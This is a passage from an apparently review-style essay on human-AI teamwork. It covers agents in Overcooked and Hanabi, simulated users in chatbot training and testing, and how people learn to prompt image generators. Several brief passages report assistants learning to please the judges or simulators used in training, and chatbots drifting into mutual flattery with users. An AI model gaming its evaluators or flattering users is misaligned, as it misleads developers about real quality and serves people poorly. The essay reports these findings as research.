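State blocking ranks first on both measures, but the order below it changes. The population at several skill levels ranks second with AI partners, but with people it delivers only slightly more than half as much soup as the copies with random actions. Asymmetric Advantages strongly affects the points column because its scores are much higher than those on the other layouts. Without it, the lower rankings change, but the skill-level population is still second and the copies with random actions are second to last.

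Part of the explanation is that the first test pairs two agents of the same kind, while the second pairs an agent with a person. An agent that is good at following may do well with a person and badly with another follower. Whatever the full explanation, a developer who chose the runner-up by testing agents with each other would have chosen a poor partner for people.

Kang and colleagues tested a reduced version of Strouse and colleagues' skill-level population, with 30 partners instead of 96 and about a thirtieth as much practice per agent. This may explain why the table also seems to contradict the strong results Strouse and colleagues reported. Other new methods that beat older ones may likewise have been compared with reduced versions of them.

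To keep the sessions short, Ahmad and colleagues tested only two agents with people: their new agent and the two-level agent. Their proxy had ranked the two-level agent third, behind the skill-level population, which came second in all five kitchens. The new agent's gain over the skill-level population may therefore be smaller than its gain over the two-level agent. The proxy scores were also a poor guide to which kitchens would be easy with people. Both agents scored much higher with people than with the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages, and much lower in Coordination Ring. A difference in episode length could not explain both results.

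Agreement between the three 2026 studies is weaker evidence than it might appear, because they all made their proxies from the recordings that Carroll and colleagues published in 2019. Zhang and colleagues' test proxy was trained on five recordings in most kitchens and three in Forced Coordination. All the 2019 recordings show two people playing together, so none of the proxies has learned how a person responds to an AI partner.

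### Hanabi and the partner people prefer

In Hanabi, two players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The best possible score is 25.

Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so players give them extra meanings, and agents trained through self-play develop their own. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no person would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues found that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired.

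Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published scores for many agents. Three of them had been tested with copies, with other AI agents and with people:

| Agent | With a copy | With other agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
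| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

SAD+AUX did far better than the rule-based agent with unfamiliar AI partners but far worse with people. The scores come from different experiments, so small differences mean little, but this difference is large. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

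Siu and colleagues had 29 people each play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent. Participants did not know which was which, and the order varied. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork. The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular because it was designed for unfamiliar partners.

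Similarly, in Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered about as much soup with the clone-trained agent as with the agent from a group that had trained together, but they preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) followed up the Hanabi result with 241 people. The final score was a worse predictor of which agents they liked than other measures, such as the variety of the agent's actions.

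Training on a shared score does not reward an agent for being likeable, and no human proxy in these studies had preferences to report. Outside an experiment, being disliked could also lower an agent's score, because people who distrust a partner can ignore its hints or stop using it.

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025) uses human proxies as test partners in Hanabi so that research groups can compare agents under the same conditions. These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, unlike the tests with people that Siu and colleagues ran. But a fixed proxy doesn't adapt to an agent over repeated games, so a high score is evidence of how well the agent would do with people who are not yet used to it.

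### Does variety make up for the missing adaptation?

One might argue that an agent can train with partners who never change, as long as they include every kind of partner. A person who changes would then switch from one familiar kind to another, and the agent could adapt.

This view has some merit, because Zhang and colleagues' agent responds to its partner's skill, and a person who improves with practice moves from "poorly trained" towards "fully trained". An agent that can help both kinds of partner should remain useful as that person improves.

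But each training partner follows the same policy for a whole episode, so training does not reward the agent for expecting a partner to change partway through. Suppose half the partners in Coordination Ring choose clockwise 80% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. After ten clockwise choices in a row, the odds are about a million to one (4¹⁰) that the partner is the clockwise kind. If a person then changed direction for good, an agent using Bayes' rule would need ten choices the other way to return to even odds. If it had allowed for a 5% chance of a change at each step, it would favour the new direction after two. A trained network will not follow this calculation exactly, and it may forget old moves anyway.

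Even an agent that follows its partner perfectly has no incentive to lead. In the earlier example, training with some partners who use convention X and others who use Y would teach the agent to recognise its partner's convention and follow it. But with a person who starts on X, the agent would never insist on the better convention, Y, because no training partner ever switched in response to what it did. Strouse and colleagues' frozen partners had a memory and so could react to events, but they had only practised with copies of themselves, which gave them no incentive to learn a stranger's convention.

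More variety among training partners is not always better. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each of four populations differed in what they would do in the same situation. In both kitchens they tested with people, their own population was the least varied, yet their agent did best. In Coordination Ring, their population scored 0.25, against 0.38 to 0.46 for the others. The agent's training in varied kitchens and its practice in prediction may have mattered more than how varied its partners' habits were.

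The choice of training partner can also matter a great deal. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, trained learning agents with various rule-based partners. Most learned to play well only with the partners they had trained with, but training with one particular partner produced a much more general policy.

Training with a varied set of fixed partners therefore partly makes up for the developer not knowing who the user will be, which reduces the model error described earlier. Such a set does not represent how the user will change because of the agent, and none of these experiments compared it with training partners who do change.

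### What a few minutes cannot show

These studies gave people little time to get used to any one agent:

| Study | Participants | Time with each type of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Five one-minute episodes, one per kitchen |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | About four one-minute episodes, each in a different kitchen |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One episode of 200 steps |
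| Kang and colleagues | 40 | Five one-minute episodes, one per kitchen |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | One session of about 20 minutes |
| Siu and colleagues | 29 | Three games of Hanabi |

In three of the studies, the agent also changed every episode or so. Kang and colleagues' participants played for 35 minutes, long enough to get better at Overcooked, but they played with each agent for a minute at a time without knowing which one it was. This design compares first impressions fairly, but it makes learning a particular agent's habits very hard. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants described partners so chaotic that "I could not find a way to adapt to them". It is unknown whether that person could have adapted after an hour with them.

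More time with the agents could change their ranking. People have the most to gain from getting used to an agent with rigid habits, because those habits cause problems at first but make the agent predictable later. They have less to learn about an agent that follows its partner, which works well from the start. If Carroll and colleagues are right that their participants were already learning to step out of the self-play agent's way, its disadvantage would probably have shrunk with more play.

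Siu and colleagues found some direct evidence of learning. Scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first (p = 0.009). But participants changed partners between the two sets, so the improvement must partly reflect practice with the game, its interface or AI partners in general. Scores also tended to rise within each set, where the partner stayed the same, but this trend was not quite significant (p = 0.06). More recent work has not studied this learning much further. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) drew on a Hanabi study in which 94 people played two games with each partner.

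Ahmad and colleagues' 20-minute sessions come closest to a test of adaptation in Overcooked. The researchers recorded every move and reward but reported only averages over whole sessions. Each session was spread over five kitchens, so comparing early and late play would not separate the effect of getting used to the agent from the effect of moving to a new kitchen. Keeping each person in one kitchen with one agent for the full 20 minutes would avoid this problem.

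## Do chatbots trained or tested on simulated users work for real users?

A chatbot's user is much harder to imitate than a partner in Overcooked, because the user can type anything, while the partner can do little more than walk around and carry things. Developers still use simulated users to train chatbots and to test finished ones. Since 2025, several research groups have compared results from simulated users with results from real people.

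### How a simulated user enters training

Standard training rewards a language model for one reply at a time. This favours replies that look complete over questions, because a question is worth nothing until the user has answered it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored each reply by the conversation that followed it. If t is the conversation up to and including the reply, g is the user's goal and f is a possible continuation, then:

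reward for the reply = E[ R*(t followed by f; g) ], averaging over continuations f

R* scores a whole conversation. It combines how well the result meets the goal with a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length.

Computing the average requires several continuations of every conversation, far more than real people could supply during training. Wu and colleagues therefore used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate the user. They gave it a goal and prompted it to behave like a typical user. It wrote the next message, the assistant replied, and they continued for a few turns.

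In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives finished code, but the code also drops common words, which the user did not want. Another reply asks about such details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher, but the new reward is higher for the question, because the simulated user's answer leads to a program that passes every test.

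A simulated user of this kind is a fixed human policy. Its replies depend on the whole conversation so far, but its network and instructions stay the same throughout training.

### CollabLLM with real writers

Wu and colleagues trained their assistant from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They had 201 people each write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each participant worked with the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions.

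Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant than with the original model, and participants took 10.4% less time. About 57% of those who used the trained assistant rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those who used the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two assistants rose.

So training with a simulated user can produce gains that carry over to real users. But as in the Minecraft study, people tried an assistant trained with only one human model, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of human model mattered.

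### Cloning the user's side of a conversation

One reason to doubt prompted simulators is that the underlying models are trained to be good assistants, whereas users leave things out, make typing errors and stop replying once they have what they need. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse simulated users.

Their alternative was behaviour cloning on the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o first wrote a short summary of what each user wanted. The new model, UserLM-8b, then learned to predict the user's opening message from this summary, each later message from the summary and the conversation so far, and when the user would stop. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant.

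UserLM's opening messages were about as varied in vocabulary as real users' messages, scoring 94.6% for diversity, compared with 94.0% for real messages and 74.4% for GPT-4o's. The choice of simulated user also changed how good an assistant appeared. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM simulated the user.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but a low score alone is weak evidence of realism, because a simulated user that garbled its request would also lower the score.

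### One assistant for each simulated user

The Minecraft study compared different human models only in simulation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, made a similar comparison for chatbots and then tested some of the results with people. They trained several assistants from the same starting model, which has 3 billion parameters. The reward, the judges and the learning algorithm were the same each time, and only the simulated user changed. The main comparison used four simulated users, all built from one 14-billion-parameter model:

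- **Role-player 1** had a goal and instructions to act like a human user.
- **Role-player 2** opened with a real user's first message and made up the rest.
- **Role-player 3** had a randomly chosen persona, such as someone impatient.
- **The fine-tuned user** learned from real users' messages in WildChat, much as UserLM did.

Each conversation had at most five exchanges, as do 91% of WildChat conversations. Two language models scored each finished conversation out of 10, and they could see the user's goal, which the assistant never saw. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

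In the user study, 283 people worked on the same three kinds of writing as in the CollabLLM study. The three assistants were the starting model (called untrained here), the one trained with role-player 1, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user. Each participant wrote with two of them at once for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message, the participant picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

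Training with role-player 1 made no detectable difference. The assistant trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with role-player 1 (53.4% to 61.1%).

A 58% win rate is a modest gain, since participants still preferred the untrained assistant about two times in five. The design may understate the benefit of training, because each assistant often had to continue a conversation that the other had shaped. If an assistant asks a question that would help two turns later, but the participant chooses the other reply, the win rate reflects little of that benefit.

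Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they had kept out of training. Each assistant wrote only the final reply, and language models not used in training checked that reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% |
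| Role-player 1 | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player 2 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player 3 | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Making the role-playing more realistic helped, but training the simulated user to imitate real users helped more. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user had its largest lead over the one trained with role-player 1 in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. The two did not differ significantly in maths and coding. The user study included only writing tasks, so it tested the kind of work where the choice of simulated user seems to matter most.

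A larger simulator helped only when it had learned from real users. Replacing role-player 3's model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain. Increasing the fine-tuned user from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 68% to 75%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned user captures real users' messages more accurately.

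Training with a poor simulated user may be worse than training with none. Another assistant was trained without a simulated user, by writing single replies to real conversation histories. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained with role-players, winning between 57% and 63% of comparisons, and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. Its training suits WildBench, which also tests single replies to real histories.

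The pattern on WildBench was the same for assistants that started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But both starting models are much smaller than commercial chatbots. A much stronger assistant might already cope with vague or impatient users, so a realistic simulator would improve it less. It might also be better at exploiting an unrealistic simulator.

### Swapping the simulated users

Suh and colleagues then tested every assistant with every simulated user. They added a second fine-tuned user, built from later conversations and never used to train the assistants. The scores are out of 100.

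| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player 1 | With role-player 2 | With role-player 3 | With fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

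With role-player 1 as the user, the first and last assistants score almost the same, 88.5 and 88.7, so a developer who tested only with this training partner would have no reason to prefer either. With the fine-tuned user, their scores differ by almost ten points, and real people could also tell the assistants apart. Suh and colleagues therefore recommend testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for a user study.

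A simulated user is an imperfect substitute for a real one. Role-player 1's assistant scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with the fine-tuned user, and also scored higher with every other simulated user, but real people did not prefer it. One likely reason is that the scores came from the judges used in training, so the assistant had learned to produce responses they score highly. A judge also stands in for the person, but it models what they value, while a simulated user models what they type, so it can make different errors.

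The difference between assistants also grew in longer conversations with the fine-tuned user, but stayed about the same with role-player 2 as the user. With the fine-tuned user, scores fell as conversations got longer, and they fell faster for role-player 2's assistant than for the fine-tuned user's. This fits the idea behind Wang and colleagues' bound, that an unexpected message early on can affect every later turn. Among real participants, the fine-tuned user's assistant also tended to win more often in later turns, although the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

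### A realistic user can become unrealistic

The fine-tuned simulated user was trained on messages people wrote to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. As the new assistant learns, it leads conversations into situations those people never encountered. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulated user may then write unrealistic messages, which the assistant can learn to exploit.

They suggest starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns. But an assistant trained only on what happens in the next turn or two may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation. Another option is to keep updating the simulated user with new conversations, as in the retraining loop described earlier, but this again requires collecting human data.

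The last row of the table is a partial check. The second fine-tuned user was trained on data from people in a later period, who mostly talked to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned user scored 82.8 with this second user and 82.5 with the original. Its skills therefore carried over to a simulation of people who used newer chatbots, although none of those people had used this assistant.

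More recently, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tried to make the frozen user more realistic by training it on real conversations and on people's accounts of why they wrote each message. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing what it asks for. Agents trained with this user averaged 29.5 points across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They also did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. However, Role-player 1's assistant had also improved with every simulated user, so this result needs a test with people.

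### Are simulated customers easier to serve?

Simulated users are also common in tests of finished agents. In the benchmark τ-bench, an AI agent works for an airline or an online shop while a language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings or orders, and must follow company policy. An automatic check then compares the final database with the correct one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

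The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. When general-purpose models played the customer, most were easier than people, and the agent succeeded in 77.8% of conversations with the easiest one. A developer relying on that simulator would expect the agent to fail 22.2% of the time, but it failed 36.4% of the time with people.

The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number straight away, while a real customer might say only that they needed help with a return. When something went wrong, real customers were more likely to complain, and simulated ones politely tried something else. An agent that always gets complete information from a patient customer has little need to ask for missing details or calm anyone down.

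To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues compared how often a behaviour occurs in the simulator (M) and in people (H):

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the rates are equal, and it falls towards 0 as one becomes much larger than the other. Applied to the overall rates for GPT-4o, the formula gives:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o | Similarity |
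|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

The paper's overall index averages six scores. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how they give information, how they handle clarification, and how they react to errors. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

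Style accounts for over 40% of that gap, so a simulator could score much better just by writing shorter, blunter messages. The index is therefore a poor guide to how well a simulator predicts success rates. GPT-4o predicted them best of the 16 simulators in the paper's main comparison, but scored only 71.2 overall. The behaviour scores also compare averages, which a simulator can match even if all its customers behave alike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) instead sorts behaviours into clusters and compares how real and simulated users are spread across them.

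The automatic check often disagreed with participants. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. The 63.6% figure is therefore not the share of customers who got what they wanted. Using a language model to rate the agent didn't solve this either. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than participants did for how human-like the agent was and for willingness to use it again.

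### Why did fine-tuned users do badly here?

Four of the simulators were fine-tuned to imitate people or play characters, but they did not score highest on the index. Their scores ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, with UserLM at 62.0. The agent succeeded less often with each of them than with real people. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the simulated users' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to realistic behaviour. In WildChat, people mostly make open-ended requests, and a simulated user needs only a short description of the goal, whereas a simulated customer has to follow a detailed script through a long conversation. Suh and colleagues expected their fine-tuned simulated user to struggle with such scripts too.

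The simulated user also has to be more precise in the customer service study than in the open-ended chat study. In chat training, an imprecise user can still expose the assistant to the kinds of messages real people write. But if the simulated customer asks for the wrong flight in the customer service test, the automatic check will probably count the agent's work as a failure. So the two results are compatible because cloning real users helped in the kind of conversation the clone had learned from, but the benefit didn't carry over to a very different kind.

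Fine-tuning itself does not seem to be the obstacle. The simulated user from Phan and colleagues, whose training included customer support scenarios, scored higher on this index than three leading general-purpose models. Better prompting has looked less promising so far. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt using what they had learned about real customers, some behaviours became more realistic, but its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

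### Errors that cancel out

An accurate average can hide large errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks from the same benchmark. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then chose 18 tasks for a study with people. GPT-4o had attempted every task five times with a simulated customer, and they picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection set the simulated success rate at 50%. With participants in the United States, the success rate was 45.2%, so the simulator looks only about five points too optimistic.

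At each level of difficulty, however, the simulated and real success rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

Part of the first difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row, so tasks picked because the agent failed them five times will usually look easier when someone tries them again. This selection does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although this figure is based on only three tasks.

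The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, more than ten points below the simulated rate. Among people aged 55 and over in these two groups, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not significant.

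### Simulated patients and real ones

People who ask a chatbot for medical advice can get far less from it than its medical knowledge would allow. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

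The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. People using the same chatbots named one less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. They were also no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. Only about a third of the conditions the chatbots suggested were relevant, and the conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be.

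Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied less, and their results only weakly predicted which combinations of chatbot and medical problem would go badly for people. To be a useful test, a simulated patient would have to leave out the same symptoms and ignore the same advice as people do.

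All three chatbots date from 2024, so current models might do better. The participants were also role-playing, and someone with a real headache may describe it differently from someone reading about one.

### How simulated users react to the assistant

A simulated user can write an opening message like a person's and still react differently to what the assistant does next. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 530 people talk to four chatbots and then rank them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment as each participant, using their personal details and stated values.

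As a group, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did. But they identified the individual person's favourite in only 32.3% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Participants were not perfectly consistent themselves, since the favourite implied by their ratings matched their explicit first choice 68.8% of the time. The simulated users also favoured whichever chatbot they saw first, ranking it top in 44.9% of cases, compared with 24.1% for people.

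Kirk and colleagues then looked at how flattery and excessive agreement changed from turn to turn. In conversations with real people, when either side flattered more, the other tended to flatter slightly more afterwards. With simulated users, the chatbots became less flattering after the user flattered them. Real people also made more attempts to build a personal relationship after the chatbot did, while simulated users consistently made many attempts, whatever the chatbot did.

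Tests with simulated users can fail to show how an assistant changes the way real users behave. Real conversations can drift towards mutual flattery, but a developer who tested the same chatbots with these simulated users would not have seen this. The effects in this study were small and arose within single conversations. None of the studies in this section followed people long enough to see whether they changed their prompts to suit a particular assistant.

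### What simulated users are good for

Despite these problems, training without simulated users would often be impractical. Suh and colleagues paid participants $10 for a session of about five turns. At that price, the 100,000 conversations in one training run would cost about $1 million, and the team did 16 such runs. Simulated users also let researchers repeat a test under the same conditions.

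Simulated users are most reliable for broad comparisons. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, they ranked the chatbots correctly but were poor at predicting what individuals would like. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people test them on a smaller set of tasks covering every subject area and both easy and hard cases. If the ranking changes with real people, the simulated result was misleading. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) likewise suggest using simulated people for quick screening and real participants before release. They point out that simulated people probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion and the variety of real users.

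## How do people learn to use an assistant?

People mostly learn to use an assistant well through practice. Researchers have measured this learning in people who write prompts for image generators, walk in motorised exoskeletons, or decide when to overrule a machine's advice.

### Running old prompts on a new model

When a better model comes out, people get better results partly because of the model and partly because they learn to write more demanding prompts. Jahani, Manning and colleagues separated these two causes in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, using experiments with 3,750 people. Each participant used one of two OpenAI image generators, DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. In one experiment, participants tried to copy a given picture as closely as possible. In the other, they designed a logo for an imaginary organisation. They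 had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus worth twice the basic pay.

If Q is the average quality of the images, the gain from the newer model splits in two:

Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts) = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket is the model's contribution and the second is the users'. The term that appears in both, Q(new model, old prompts), corresponds to J(h₀, R) in the earlier split of the gap. The researchers measured it by running the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. They call this replay. It works because the generators processed each prompt independently of earlier ones. In a conversation, replay would work only for the first message, because a user's second message responds to what the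 old model wrote.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the newer model, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7.2% |
| Change in the gain with automatic rewriting | −58% | +3.2% (not significant) |

In both tasks, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer than people using DALL-E 2 did. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was about the same, so the extra words were probably useful description. When the researchers ran these longer prompts on DALL-E 2, the images were no better than those from DALL-E 2 users' own prompts. What people had learned therefore helped only with the model they had learned it on.

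Prompting's shares of the improvement exaggerate the difference between the tasks. The changed prompts raised scores by about 0.09 standard deviations in copying and 0.04 in logo design, while the better model raised them by about 0.10 and 0.53. Prompting's share is small in logo design largely because the model had improved so much at that task. Neither prompting estimate is precise (p = 0.024 for copying and p = 0.10 for logos). The scoring also differed, since software measured how similar each copy was to its target, while a language model compared pairs of logos. Human raters had disagreed too much about the logos to give stable scores.

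Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of effort. Quality is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's ability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into prompts. Each unit of effort subtracts k from the payoff, so the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k) / (θs). With s = 1 and k = 0.01, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best effort from 7.8 to 4.6. When k is small, as the researchers assume, the formula implies that people should put less work into prompts for a better model, giving up a little of the quality they could have had. Participants instead wrote more, and in the copying task they got better pictures for it. The formula treats ability and effort as substitutes, but in the experiment, detail that was useless with DALL-E 2 became useful with DALL-E 3.

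### Can software do the adapting?

A third group in each experiment used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrites every prompt before the image generator receives it. Participants did not know about this step. In the copying task, the rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the newer model (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%), but it made no significant difference in logo design.

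The rewriting often added detail, which can improve a logo but makes a copy less faithful. Hidden rewriting may also make the generator harder to learn, because people cannot tell which of their words changed the picture. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Either way, adding this step to help beginners may take control away from people who have learned to be precise.

No participant in these experiments switched models. The "old prompts" came from a separate group who spent one session with DALL-E 2. The results therefore show how quickly people learn how a model behaves, but not how easily they drop habits formed over months with its predecessor. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "every model is going to have its idiosyncrasies" and that users need to learn them.

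### Habits that form within a few conversations

Outside the laboratory, people seem to explore briefly and then settle into habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection also used to train several of the simulated users described earlier. The study separated what each opening message asked for from the wording around the request, such as "please write me" or "I want you to". Users settled on their wording within a handful of conversations and then reused it for very different tasks. Wording they tried early was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later.

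When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. So a fixed human policy may describe an individual's wording fairly well after the first few conversations, but only until the assistant changes.

Users do not necessarily settle into good habits. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its assistant Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for factors such as country and choice of model.

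This gap could mean that people improve with practice, but Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been different from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Such departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 60%. If 80% of the first half and 40% of the second are still using the assistant six months later, the remaining users average 63%, although nobody has improved. Zhu and colleagues found that users whose early wording was more varied kept using the chatbot for longer, which could produce a similar effect. Following the same people from their first day would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

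### Two hours to learn to walk

Learning is easier to measure when the assistant helps with a physical task. In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) studied 15 people who had never worn an exoskeleton, a motorized frame that helps the wearer move. Participants walked on a treadmill with a powered frame on each ankle while the researchers estimated their energy use from their breathing. The energy savings below are relative to walking in the same frames with the help switched off.

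The standard setting applied the same pattern of force at every step. It was an average of the settings that had suited ten people in a two-day pilot, so it was itself designed for near-beginners. After a day of tests, participants trained for 72 minutes a day, usually on five days, in three groups of five:

- The standard group used only the standard setting.
- The continued-tuning group walked while an algorithm searched for each person's best setting. It tried several settings for two minutes each, ranked them by energy use, and chose new ones near the best. Each day it resumed where it had stopped.
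- The restarted-tuning group had the same algorithm, but it went back to the beginning every day, so these participants kept meeting unfamiliar settings.

On the first day, the standard setting saved participants 10% on average. By the end, the results were:

| Group | Saving with the standard setting | Saving with own tuned setting | Time to become expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | – | 218 min |
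| Continued tuning | 31% | 39% | 131 min |
| Restarted tuning | 18% | 12% | 81 min |

To estimate the time needed to become expert, Poggensee and Collins fitted a curve to each group's energy use with the standard setting:

energy use after t minutes of assisted walking = a + a₀ · e^(−ωt)

Here a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is how far above it people start, and ω is how fast they improve. The researchers counted people as expert once the curve was within 5% of a, which took 109 minutes for all 15 participants together. The restarted-tuning group took only 81 minutes, but its energy use settled at a relatively high level. The researchers suggest that these participants may have adopted a cautious way of walking that was tolerable with every setting but didn't take advantage of the good ones. Some variety sped up learning, but too much prevented people from mastering any one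 pattern.

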